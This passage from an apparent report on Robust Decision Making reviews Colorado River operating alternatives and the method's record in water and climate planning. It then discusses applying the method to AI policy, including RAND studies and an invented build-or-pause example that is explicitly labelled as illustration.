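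The comparison is easy to understand but rests on a margin of 0.1 maf, less than 1 per cent of the flow. A limit of 11.7 maf would have reversed the conclusion: Powell would have been likely to fail only in a drought worse than any on record. The final version provides stronger evidence. Under Supply Driven, Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet at least once from 2027 to 2036 if flow over that decade averaged 12.5 maf or less. Seven of the ten-year periods ending between 2000 and 2025 were that dry.

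### How the alternatives compared

The table gives results from the final version. The percentages cover 2027 to 2039, and the flow limits cover 2027 to 2036. Shortages are the largest annual cuts below Lake Mead, including assumed cuts to Mexico.

| Alternative | Largest shortage | Futures with Powell always above 3,500 ft | Futures with Mead always above 975 ft | Average flow at which Powell is likely to fail |
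|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 maf | 4% | 32% | 19.6 maf |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 maf | 19% | 62% | 11.9 maf |
| Supply Driven, cuts by priority | 2.1 maf | 35% | 69% | 12.5 maf |
| Supply Driven, proportional cuts | 2.1 maf | 35% | 81% | 12.5 maf |
| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 maf | 58% | 72% | 10.1 maf |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 maf | 81% | 74% | 9.3 maf |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 maf | 94% | 77% | 8.1 maf |

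No Action would return to rules like those in use before 2007, and Lake Powell would probably fail even if flows averaged 19.6 maf, more than in any ten-year period since 1906. Continuing the current strategies isn't safe either, since their limit of 12.1 maf equals the actual average for 2016 to 2025.

The plans that protect Powell best hold more water there in dry years and impose large cuts downstream. They don't necessarily protect Mead best. Supply Driven with proportional cuts scores highest for Mead but does badly at Powell. If the cuts instead follow the legal order of priority, its score for Mead drops from 81 to 69 per cent, because of how the sharing rule interacts with the model's assumptions about water that users save and store in the lake.

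In the driest futures, with flows below 10 maf, no plan works well. Even under the three most protective plans, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in 49 to 59 per cent of months.

The weaker plans rank differently on two of the measures. Supply Driven keeps Powell above 3,500 feet in more futures than Basic Coordination does, but its flow limit is worse.

The flow limits are also easy to misread, because failures can occur above them. The Bureau of Reclamation judges the preferred alternative "reasonably unlikely to be vulnerable" in the next ten years because flows have never averaged as little as the limit of 10.1 maf for a decade. Yet roughly three quarters of the traces average more than 11 maf from 2027 to 2039, and Powell stays above 3,500 feet in only 58 per cent of futures. At least one future in six therefore seems to combine flows above the limit with a failure, though some of those failures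 may come after 2036. To judge the limit, readers also need to know its coverage, which is the share of all failures that occur when flows are below it.

### Letting the parties design their own plans

Reclamation also tried to widen the range of plans being tested. In November 2023 it launched a public web tool, built with the company Virga Labs. Users could choose among hundreds of strategies for releasing water from Powell and cutting deliveries from Mead, or design their own. The tool then ran each new strategy through thousands of futures and calculated its robustness and vulnerabilities against goals the user set. The agency also gave six training webinars on the models and methods.

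By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the tool played a major part in shaping Maximum Operational Flexibility, which drew on a proposal from conservation groups. It also helped the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service define the goals behind Powell's operation under Enhanced Coordination. These two alternatives have the highest scores for protecting Powell.

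This is good evidence that the tool helped people find strong candidates by that measure, but weaker evidence that they understood each other's positions better, because registrations and saved strategies don't record whether anyone changed their mind. Reclamation chose neither alternative. Both would impose large shortages on the Lower Basin, and the agency wanted to balance those losses against protecting the reservoirs.

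### A framework in place of an agreement

Reclamation had wanted rules that would last about 20 years, preferably ones the states had agreed on. By June 2026, in the river's worst water year on record, the negotiations were deadlocked. The agency announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states could not agree (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*).

The final version added this plan as the preferred alternative. It is a framework that runs to 2036, and Reclamation expects to issue new operating rules under it every two years. The framework limits cuts to the Lower Basin states to 3.0 maf a year and annual releases from Powell to between 5.0 and 12.0 maf. If projections put Powell below 3,500 feet or Mead below 1,000 feet, Reclamation must consult on further action. If the states reach an agreement, Reclamation gives it priority when writing the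 next set of rules.

This adaptive strategy is looser than the Inland Empire agency's fixed rule. Officials have signposts and a range of permitted actions, but will decide most of the details later. Analysts couldn't simulate decisions that hadn't been made, so they modelled a representative version with definite rules. The preferred alternative's scores are for that version, and the rules officials eventually adopt could perform better or worse.

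Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the final decision and the rules for 2027 and 2028 on 21 August 2026. Both reservoirs had just reached record lows. Together they held the least water since before Powell began filling in 1963, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

### The dispute over who loses water

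The cuts for 2027 and 2028 fall on Arizona, California and Nevada. Hager (2026) reports in *None for Utah, but big cuts for Arizona* that Utah faces no cuts and that cities around Phoenix and Tucson will suffer most. Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27 per cent of its supply, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026).

Nevada sued the Interior Department in August, and Arizona joined the case in October. Myskow (2026), in *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government's Plan for the Colorado River*, reports Arizona's claim that the cuts would devastate its economy. The Central Arizona Project, which supplies the state's most populated areas, then asked to join. *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit* (Edwards, 2026) reports the project's argument that the federal decisions violate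 the Compact and allow an existing breach to continue. Upper Basin leaders reply that their states already impose mandatory reductions when local supplies run short.

These objections are mainly about law and fairness. The two sides could accept every streamflow trace and flow limit and still disagree about who should lose water, because their claims depend on what the Compact requires.

The choice of alternatives also limited what the analysis could show. The largest Lower Basin shortage varies from 0.6 to 4.0 maf across the alternatives. Upper Basin conservation is only about 0.2 maf a year in most of the alternatives that include any, and rises to 0.35 in one. The agency restricted its study to operations from Lake Powell downstream, apart from some releases and stored savings from above it, and left out the specific measures that Upper Basin users might take to save water. Readers can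 therefore see how much protection a larger Lower Basin cut would provide, but they can't compare it with an equally large cut upstream, which may be the most important comparison for a Lower Basin negotiator.

The states might have been even further apart without the analysis, though nobody can test this. Its clearest achievement was making weak plans hard to defend. A state can still argue for smaller cuts, but it now has to explain how the reservoirs would survive another decade like the last one.

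In late October, the three Lower Basin states were still negotiating an agreement among themselves that would last through 2028. In early November, the federal government asked for more time to respond to Arizona's lawsuit (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

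## Judging the record in water and climate planning

An agency can carry out an RDM study and keep its old plan, or change its plan and end up no better off. Evidence that agencies use the method is easy to find. RAND's *Planning for an Uncertain Future*, for example, describes a study for the San Bernardino Valley Municipal Water District in California, which suggested that managing demand could make the district much less vulnerable to drought. Showing that a study changed a plan requires knowing what the agency would have done without it. The Inland Empire agency sped up its recycling after RAND's study, but may have wanted to do so anyway. Showing that the new plan was better also requires comparing how the two plans performed, and an agency can carry out only one.

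### Demand scenarios in California

Groves and Lempert's 2007 paper, *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, was the first to derive scenarios from the failures in a database of model runs. California's 2005 water plan had used three stories about demand in 2030. One continued current trends, and the other two assumed more and less resource-intensive growth. Such stories are easy to follow, but a water manager can't tell from them whether the differences between them matter to any decision.

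Groves and Lempert instead built their scenarios around the failures of one leading strategy, so managers had a reason to care about each scenario.

The paper demonstrated a method on a realistic problem, so it is weak evidence that any agency planned differently. It did lead to further use of RDM, in a pilot study by RAND analysts for the 2013 update of the state's water plan.

### Dams and power stations in Africa

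African governments plan to build many dams, irrigation canals and hydropower stations that will last for most of the century, and climate models differ on whether some of the rivers will shrink or grow. *Enhancing the Climate Resilience of Africa's Infrastructure*, a 2015 World Bank study by Cervigni and colleagues, tested these plans in seven river basins, including the Congo, the Nile and the Zambezi, and in the continent's regional electricity networks.

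If governments ignored climate change, they would lose 5 to 60 per cent of their hydropower revenue in the driest futures, depending on the basin. In the wettest futures they would miss out on extra revenue worth 15 to 130 per cent of the baseline, because their power stations would be too small to use the additional water. The study treated both as regrets and warned that adapting to the wrong climate could be as costly as not adapting.

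In an invented example, a small power station earns 90 in a dry future and 120 in a wet one, a large station earns 60 and 200, and a medium one earns 75 and 180. If a government expects drought and builds the small station, but the climate turns wet, it will earn 80 less than it would have with the large one. If it builds the large station and the climate turns dry, it will earn 30 less than it would have with the small one. The medium station is never the best choice, but its largest shortfall, or regret, is only 20. Cervigni and colleagues estimated that designs chosen to balance the two risks could cut the largest regrets by half or more.

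That saving is a model estimate. A government will receive it only if it redesigns the project, the climate stays within the range tested, and the model's river flows and electricity prices are roughly right. The study gives governments a good reason to design dams differently, but its regret figures can't show whether any government has done so.

### Louisiana's coast

Louisiana offers the best evidence among these cases that a method influenced real choices. The state is losing coastal land to the sea, and its Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority must choose among hundreds of projects, such as levees to reduce flooding and diversions of river sediment to build land. According to RAND's *Taking a Comprehensive Planning Approach to Address Coastal Vulnerabilities*, the authority asked for help because the people affected had competing interests and the uncertainties were deep. RAND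 built a planning tool that selects projects within a limited budget over 50 years, and the state chose investments that performed well under different assumptions.

The authority has kept using the tool, revising it for the state's 2017 plan and again for the 2023 plan (CPRA 2021). The 2023 version divides the work into two periods and models how restoration projects in the first would change the landscape before selecting projects for the second. CPRA's *Planning Tool Methods and Results* (2023) reports that the analysts also searched for a set of projects that would perform well across all the scenarios they considered.

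This search can change which projects the state selects. In slides on the plan due in 2029, Wilson (2025) ranks the candidate projects under two environmental scenarios. Some projects keep their rank in both, but others rank much higher in one than in the other, so a planner who relied on either scenario alone would have picked a somewhat different list. Few other applications offer even this much evidence of what an agency would have done otherwise. But comparing two scenarios is much simpler than searching thousands of futures for a box, so Louisiana's experience supports testing for robustness more than scenario discovery.

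Nobody can yet say how well the plans have worked. *Louisiana's 2012 Coastal Master Plan* estimates that its projects would reduce potential storm-surge damage by $5.3 billion to $18 billion, end the net loss of land after 20 years and produce a net gain each year after 30. The first land projection can't be checked until 2032, and it assumes that the state builds what it planned. In July 2025 Louisiana cancelled one of the plan's most important projects, a channel to carry Mississippi sediment into the Barataria Basin, after its cost had risen to about $3 billion and fishing communities had opposed it.

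### Experiments with users

Researchers can study how people use scenarios without waiting decades, but few have. Phadnis (2017) reviewed research on scenario planning in general, which companies have used since at least the 1970s, and found only three experiments on whether it influenced managers' judgement. All three used students as participants. Two measured whether scenarios made people more or less confident, and they reached opposite conclusions.

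Parker and colleagues tested discovered scenarios directly, with two behavioural experiments and interviews. The experiments concerned the rotated boxes described earlier, whose conditions combine several factors. People preferred the more accurate and simpler scenarios, but mainly when the combined factors were similar in kind. This makes sense because extra demand and lost supply are both amounts of water, so a water manager can easily add them, whereas a weighted sum of rainfall and interest rates means very little.

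In the interviews, experts compared discovered scenarios with traditionally written ones. They found the traditional scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping a problem. They thought the discovered scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. An agency might therefore want to use both, at different stages. However, these are opinions, and a tool that people find useful may not improve their decisions.

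In an experiment reported in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for a fishery with several management goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a wide range of strategies. The tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other.

The two groups explored the strategies in much the same way, so scenarios didn't make people search more widely. But the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, and this seemed to be mostly because its members paid more attention to the worst futures.

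This is the most direct evidence that presenting uncertainty as scenarios changes decisions. It is harder to say whether the decisions improve, because the method's supporters already favoured robust strategies. If the worst futures are very unlikely, people who focus on them may give up too much fish for too little safety. To score the two groups' choices, researchers would have to decide how much weight to give each future, which is the problem Mogensen and Thorstad identified in the decision rule itself. Both groups also had a tool for exploring many options, so the experiment can't show how either would compare with planners without one.

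### A pilot in three Swedish municipalities

Wester (2021), in *Robust municipal decision making?*, tried a simplified method in three Swedish coastal municipalities with between 25,000 and 100,000 inhabitants, each of which was considering new housing in an area exposed to sea-level rise. The method took three principles from RDM and related approaches: making uncertainty explicit, starting from local vulnerabilities, and planning measures that can change later. It didn't include an algorithm for finding scenarios.

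Staff attended three day-long workshops, held a few weeks apart. In the first, they agreed on a goal for the area and decided how often they could tolerate particular failures. One municipality could accept flood damage to property once in 100 years, but rescue services being unable to reach the area only once in 1,000 years. The researchers then mapped the area at different sea levels. In the second workshop, staff used the maps to find weak points and suggest remedies, such as barriers, moving people out of ground floors, or stocking care homes with dried food. In the third, they compared sequences of these measures, called adaptive pathways, and each municipality chose one to study further.

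Wester's team conducted 32 interviews with 18 participants, before the workshops and again three to five months afterwards. The participants valued working with other departments, which they rarely did in their normal routine. They also noticed that nobody had invited the rescue and social services. Talking about a familiar neighbourhood made the uncertainty feel more concrete. The study had no comparison group, so some of these benefits might have come from any well-run series of meetings.

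At the later interviews, participants remembered the method poorly. They had trouble recalling the difference between a goal and the conditions under which they could accept missing it. Most couldn't at first remember the measures they had suggested, although a map of the pathways helped.

Several things made continued use unlikely:

- Skills: the municipalities relied on the researchers to run the workshops and prepare the maps. Staff had been able to follow a national guideline of one metre of sea-level rise by 2100, which required no local analysis.
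- Cost: nobody had priced the pathways, and staff thought it unreasonable to take a proposal to politicians without a price.
- Politics: councillors serve four-year terms, while the floods might be 50 or 100 years away. Some staff avoided presenting the worst case because it might look like scaremongering. One admitted to choosing a middle scenario while knowing that the worst one was the right basis for planning.
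- Time: participants thought three days was too much to spend regularly. They wanted a shorter version but couldn't say which parts to keep.

Many participants wished politicians had attended but thought it unrealistic to expect them to. Wester concludes that the principles suit municipal planning but that wider adoption seems unrealistic under present conditions. This fits the Inland Empire agency's later decision to use ordinary scenario planning because RDM was harder and more expensive. A small municipality would find a full RDM study even more demanding.

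### Whether the findings depend on the sample

Even an agency that has the resources for the full method needs to know how far its results depend on the analysts' choice of futures. Many analysts call their studies "scenario neutral" because they spread futures evenly over a range and leave questions of likelihood until later. Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues (2020) tested this claim in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, using the upstream part of the Colorado River basin in the state of Colorado. Hundreds of users hold water rights there, and in a shortage the law generally favours those with the oldest rights.

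The researchers used four sets of futures to assess the users' vulnerability to changing river conditions. The first spread the conditions evenly around recent history, the second followed climate projections, and the third followed reconstructions of the distant past. The fourth spread the conditions evenly over a range wide enough to include the other three sets. For each set, the researchers used variance-based sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of the variation in a result comes from each uncertain factor.

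A small invented example shows how the choice of range can affect the answer. Suppose each 1 per cent fall in river flow adds 2 units to a town's shortage, and each 1 per cent rise in demand adds 1 unit. If the factors vary independently and evenly over their ranges, each one contributes:

variance = (effect per 1 per cent)² × (width of range)² ÷ 12

| Range tested | Share of variance from flow | Share of variance from demand |
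|---|---|---|
| Flow falls 0–10%, demand rises 0–10% | 80% | 20% |
| Flow falls 0–10%, demand rises 0–40% | 20% | 80% |

The town and its river are the same in both rows. An analyst who used the narrow range for demand would tell the town to monitor the river, while one who used the wide range would tell it to monitor demand.

Quinn and colleagues found differences of this kind in their much larger model. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, reports that the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of factors to monitor could vary starkly from one set of futures to another. The ranking of users by robustness also changed. Reed, one of the researchers, concludes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) that no way of exploring such problems is strictly neutral.

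This is a serious problem for signposts, because an agency may spend decades monitoring the wrong thing. It's less serious for the conditions of failure, which may stay much the same however analysts space or weight the futures. They did for the reservoir plan described earlier and in the 2012 Colorado River study. But that study looked at failures of the whole system, and results for individual users may depend more on those choices.

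Combining users into groups can hide other problems. Reed describes related work in the same basin by Hadjimichael and colleagues, who found that people with older rights are not always safer and that neighbouring farmers with similar rights can be vulnerable to very different conditions. A scenario built around "agriculture" could miss both findings.

Reed advises exploring different ways of sampling as well as different futures. Analysts can repeat scenario discovery on several sets of futures and give most weight to the conditions that keep appearing. This multiplies the number of model runs, so it is easiest with a fast model.

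### Evidence before the outcome is known

The main doubt about RDM's record is that most of its plans are meant to work for decades, and nobody has yet seen how they turn out. Even when the results are in, the outcome of one plan will be weak evidence about the method behind it, because a plan's success depends on how mild or dry the climate turns out to be as well as on how sensible the plan was.

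Researchers would have to compare many plans. Suppose ordinary plans fail 30 per cent of the time and RDM plans fail 20 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need roughly:

plans in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² = 290

Agencies would also have to be randomly assigned to the two methods, which is unlikely to happen. Without random assignment, the comparison could be skewed, because an agency that can afford RDM probably has better staff and data as well.

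Supporters can reply that decision makers have to choose a method now, and that the quality of the process is a reasonable guide. RDM analysts make assumptions visible, test plans against conditions that planners might otherwise ignore, and sometimes find inexpensive ways to fix them. The experiment by Gong and colleagues suggests that presenting scenarios directs attention to bad futures. These strengths are some evidence in RDM's favor, just as an engineer's calculations are evidence that a bridge will hold before a storm tests it. But engineers trust those calculations because similar bridges have survived storms, and RDM has no comparable history.

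Planning from forecasts also has a long record, with some bad failures, such as Ho Chi Minh City's drainage system and earlier projections for the Colorado River. *A history of futures*, a review of 60 years of Dutch water studies, found that planners came to consider more scenarios but often still designed strategies for just one. None of the scenarios included surprises, and most extrapolated existing trends.

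These failures are good evidence against relying on a single forecast but weaker evidence for RDM, because planners have cheaper alternatives, such as adding a safety margin or checking a plan against a few contrasting scenarios. The record may also overrepresent failures, since people are more likely to investigate a forecast that led to a disaster than one that led to an adequate reservoir.

Researchers could get some better evidence by going back to a decision from the 1990s, giving analysts only the data available at the time, and comparing the plan they produce with what the agency built. The analysts would have to come from outside the region, because local analysts might remember what happened. Agencies can also check failure conditions sooner than they can check whole plans. If a study finds that a reservoir will run short whenever flows stay below some limit for ten years, the agency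 can test the finding after the first such decade, provided it hasn't changed the plan in the meantime.

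## Setting up a vulnerability analysis for AI strategy

People who work on AI policy disagree about the future at least as much as water planners do. They give very different odds that developers will be able to control highly capable AI, and that an agreement to slow AI development would hold. Some have proposed using RDM and related methods for AI governance since at least 2022, but the early proposals explained the methods in general terms and did not test any AI policy in a model.

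The acceleration in the title of Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) is the growth of human activity and its effects on the planet over the past 75 years, not progress in AI. But Lempert's objections to relying on predictions would apply to AI policy too. RAND published an RDM study about AI in May 2025.

### Automation policy in thousands of futures

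*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) examines how governments could influence automation to achieve economic growth without a large rise in inequality. Its model includes two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation replaces people in tasks they do now, while vertical automation improves processes that machines already do.

Sytsma combined incentives and disincentives for automation into 81 policy packages and tested them across thousands of futures. The futures varied in how fast automation proceeds, how much it raises productivity, and how strongly tasks complement one another in production. The measures used to evaluate the packages included growth in income, growth in inequality, regret, and robustness, defined as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across the futures.

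The best packages all included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. The best policy on horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself. This is useful because officials who can't agree on a growth forecast may still be able to discuss those two factors. Sytsma also found that very fast growth required increasingly specific combinations of technology and policy, even if a government accepted more inequality.

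The robustness score is a probability only if one accepts how the study weights its futures, as in the earlier dispute about hidden probabilities. The main advice, to subsidise vertical automation and restrain horizontal automation, would also be hard for governments to follow at present, because officials would have to tell the two apart in real companies. Sytsma recommends that researchers develop better measures for this.

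### Other economic models of AI

A second RAND study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), comes closer to the question of whether to restrict AI. It compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them and copy itself. It simulated the years 2025 to 2045 using the Monte Carlo method, which draws the uncertain inputs at random for each run.

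Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. The median difference was 2.6 points, and a minority of runs with explosive growth pulled the average above it. In a regression tree, which works like the classification trees described earlier but predicts a number, the two most important factors were how much computing power an AI agent needs to run and how much of the economy's investment goes into computing.

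Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2 per cent of the runs. This happened only when the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. If growth were the only goal, those conditions would be Agent World's vulnerability.

Growth is not the only goal, and the model assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Sytsma therefore calculated that the benefits missing from the model, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on attitudes to risk, to justify giving up Agent World until 2045.

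This is a break-even figure like the one in the restaurant example. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would cost as much as 50 years of GDP. Restricting AI to tools would then break even if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 50 and 2.8 ÷ 50), and a larger reduction would make it worthwhile. At 500 years of GDP, the break-even reduction would be 0.24 to 0.56 points. People who disagree about restricting AI can use this calculation to see whether they differ about the size of the catastrophe or about how much a restriction would reduce its probability.

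RAND has also modelled competition between two economic blocs. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) looked for conditions under which an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas, becomes permanent. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology, adoption and hardware. In some runs, the follower catches up as technology spreads. In others, the leader's wider use of AI generates data and profits that lead to better AI and more hardware, and the gap keeps growing.

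Sytsma then tested actions the follower could take and found that acting while the gap was small worked much better than acting later. The follower could delay or avoid a permanent gap that came from reinvested profits or learning through use, but could do little once AI was rapidly improving itself. A follower would therefore need to know which process was under way before choosing a response. The model leaves out misuse, loss of control and alignment failure.

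Other studies start from scenarios that researchers choose in advance. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to study three of them. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. In the extreme one, growth reaches 15 per cent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Three scenarios are easy to remember, but they can't show where between them unemployment becomes unmanageable. Scenario discovery on the same model could look for that point.

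Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* covers more policies, comparing 24 labour, welfare and tax measures at levels of disruption ranging from mild to one where the economy no longer needs human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is below a set level. This resembles the trade-off step of RDM, but an analyst would still need to search for the conditions under which the strategy would fail.

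Analysts attempting that kind of search can start from an existing model. *GATE* (2025) links progress in computing power and algorithms to automation and economic growth, and has an online version in which users can change the assumptions and the policies. Regulators have made little use of such tools. According to *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), none of the major frameworks for governing AI includes systematic simulation of the rules' effects. The European Union prepared its AI Act through consultation, impact assessment and legal analysis, without simulating how companies might reorganise to keep their products out of the high-risk category.

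### RAND's games

RAND has also explored AI futures through role-play. In its Day After AGI exercises, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants face a crisis that is also a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the group as it works out what the crisis means and what the government should do.

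In November 2026, Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) published the largest set of results so far, from 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and the other about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers, and Shenk, Girven and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

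The 26 games repeated two starting points, so agreement among them doesn't amount to failure in 26 different futures. The results provide a lot of evidence about how informed people react to those two starting points, but little about which other conditions would be just as bad, or harmless. Nobody can calculate coverage or density from them. They also show only that the players expected existing tools to fail, not that the tools would fail.

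Games are better than algorithms at an earlier stage, because a player can suggest a response that no analyst had listed or point out that a plan depends on an official who lacks the legal authority to act. Analysts can add these suggestions directly to the framing table as new levers and uncertain factors. Participants in a June 2024 workshop on AI tried another way of generating ideas, called backcasting, which starts from a future that people want and works backward to the steps that could lead there (RAND, 2025).

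The games produce more ideas than a government can pay for. After a game about AI and biological threats, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) listed proposed capabilities, including monitoring the spread of dangerous AI, better biological surveillance, and more intelligence work. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests giving priority to capabilities that are useful in many possible futures or that offer cheap protection against the worst ones. The paper recommends RDM as one way to select them, with a new review whenever events reach a signpost agreed in advance. This is a proposal, and a government would still need a model or a panel of experts to judge how each capability performs in each future.

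### An invented example: build or pause

None of these studies compares building advanced AI now with pausing first. The following example does, but its rules and numbers are invented, so it illustrates the method and is not evidence about AI.

Three uncertain factors each take whole-number levels from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 futures:

- Alignment difficulty (A): at 1, almost any method works. At 10, nothing developers know how to do is enough.
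- Leakage (L): how much development continues elsewhere during a pause.
- Safety progress (S): how much researchers learn about controlling AI during a pause.

A strategy fails if it ends in a catastrophe caused by AI that people can't control. The strategy of building now fails whenever A is at least 5, because developers have only today's methods.

Pausing can fail in two ways. If L is at least 7, careful developers stop while less careful ones carry on, so the strategy fails even if alignment is only moderately difficult (A at least 3). If L is 6 or less, the pause holds, but the strategy still fails if alignment is hard (A at least 5) and researchers make little use of the time (S at most 2).

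| Strategy | Conditions of failure | Futures that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | A at least 5 | 6 × 10 × 10 = 600 |
| Pause | L at least 7 and A at least 3 | 4 × 8 × 10 = 320 |
| Pause | L at most 6, A at least 5 and S at most 2 | 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 |

Pausing therefore fails in 392 futures. In a real study, the analyst would have only the list of results and would have to find the rules from it. PRIM removes one level at a time. After two cuts to A and six to L, it reaches the box "L at least 7 and A at least 3". All 320 futures in the box are failures, so its density is 1.0. The box contains 320 of the 392 failures, so its coverage is 0.82. A second search of the remaining 680 futures can find the other 72 failures.

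It also helps to compare the two strategies future by future.

| Result | Futures |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | 320 |
| Both fail | 312 |
| Only pausing succeeds | 288 |
| Only building succeeds | 80 |

The choice between building and pausing makes a difference in 368 futures. Building is better in 80 of them, where leakage is high and alignment is moderately difficult (A is 3 or 4). Pausing is better in the other 288, where alignment is hard, the pause holds, and researchers make progress.

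### How the sample affects the answer

By the count of failures, pausing looks safer, at 39 per cent against 60. But that ranking depends on which futures the analyst includes.

| Futures sampled | Building fails | Pausing fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60% | 39% |
| Only L of 7 or more | 60% | 80% |
| Only L of 6 or less | 60% | 12% |
| Only A of 5 or more | 100% | 52% |
| Only A of 4 or less | 0% | 20% |

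Two analysts could run the same model correctly and reach opposite conclusions because they sampled different futures. One who thinks that rivals would never respect a pause might sample only futures with L of 7 or more and report that building is safer. Another who trusts international agreements might sample only futures with L below 7 and report that pausing is five times as safe.

As in the reservoir example, the conditions of failure don't change in this way. Pausing still fails in every future with L of 7 or more and A of 3 or more, so the density of the box stays at 1.0 in any sample that includes part of it. Its coverage does change, rising to 1.0 in the high-leakage sample because that sample excludes the low-leakage failures that fall outside the box.

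An algorithm can find a limit only if the sample includes futures on both sides of it. With only high-leakage futures, PRIM could find the limit on A but not the one on L, because L would be 7 or more in every sampled future. The analyst would have to remember that the finding applies only to high leakage. Sampling the full range and debating the weights afterwards avoids this problem.

### Repairing the pause

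The larger box suggests one possible fix, an adaptive strategy that starts with a pause and resumes building if leakage turns out to be 7 or more. It fails only in the 312 futures in which both original strategies fail. This result assumes that officials can measure leakage in time, which is doubtful.

A shaping action can prevent more failures. Suppose an agreement with inspections could reduce leakage by three levels. Only futures that started at an L of 10 would still have high leakage, so failures from leakage would fall from 320 to 80. Failures from slow research would rise from 72 to 108, because the pause would now hold in more futures, including some where researchers waste it. That would make 188 failures in total. If extra funding also raised safety progress by two levels, the 108 failures from slow research would disappear, leaving 80.

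These gains come from the assumed effects of the agreement and the funding. A fair study would also let supporters of building improve their strategy. If stricter testing let developers cope with A values of 5 and 6, building would fail in 400 futures instead of 600, about as many as the unrepaired pause does.

### What each side has to believe

If no agreement is available, the parties are left with the two original strategies. They can then use the trade-off calculation from the water studies, with the probability of high leakage in place of the probability of drought. With A and S spread evenly over their levels, building always fails 60 per cent of the time, while pausing fails 80 per cent of the time with high leakage and 12 per cent without it. The two strategies are equally safe when:

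probability of high leakage = (0.60 − 0.12) ÷ (0.80 − 0.12) = 0.71

Someone should build if they put the chance of high leakage above 71 per cent, and pause if they put it lower. This threshold depends on their beliefs about alignment, so the calculation is worth repeating for other views. It keeps safety progress evenly spread and assumes the three factors are independent.

| View of alignment | A of 1–2 | A of 3–4 | A of 5–10 | Build if the chance of high leakage is above |
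|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 40% | 40% | 20% | 29% |
| Even spread | 20% | 20% | 60% | 71% |
| Pessimistic | 5% | 5% | 90% | 94% |

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist about alignment both think there is a 60 per cent chance of high leakage. The optimist should build and the pessimist should pause. They already agree about how other countries will behave, so they should discuss alignment to resolve their disagreement. Two pessimists who put the chance of high leakage at 50 and 90 per cent don't need to settle their difference, because both should pause.

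Whatever one believes about alignment, pausing never does better than building if leakage is certain to be 7 or more, because building then succeeds in every future where pausing does and in 80 others. A supporter of pausing therefore has to believe there is a real chance of keeping leakage below 7. By the same reasoning, building never does better than pausing if leakage is certain to be 6 or less, so a supporter of building has to believe that leakage might reach 7. Optimism about alignment isn't enough, because it makes both strategies look safer.

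That last step ignores the benefits that waiting would delay. If a pause delays new medicines, for example, an optimist may prefer to build even with no leakage, because both strategies are then likely to be safe and building brings the medicines sooner. The parties would need to add such benefits as a second measure and say how much extra risk they would accept to get them earlier.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios and to answer conditional questions about how the outlook would change under different policies. In the build-or-pause example, a forecast of leakage would help anyone whose estimate of it is close to the crossing. The date AGI will arrive is not among the three factors, so forecasting it would not help anyone choose.

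## Where the method falls short for AI strategy

The build-or-pause example used invented rules, so nobody could argue about where pausing failed. A study meant to advise a government would need rules that people had some reason to believe, and would also have to account for rivals who react to the plan and warnings that may come too late.

### No trusted model

Analysts of the Colorado River have flow estimates going back to 1906 and know how much water Lake Powell holds at each level, so they can check their model against the past and look for mistakes. Nobody has an equivalent record for AI. Modern AI development has a short history, developers have changed their methods several times during it, and no loss of control has been large enough to test a model of catastrophe.

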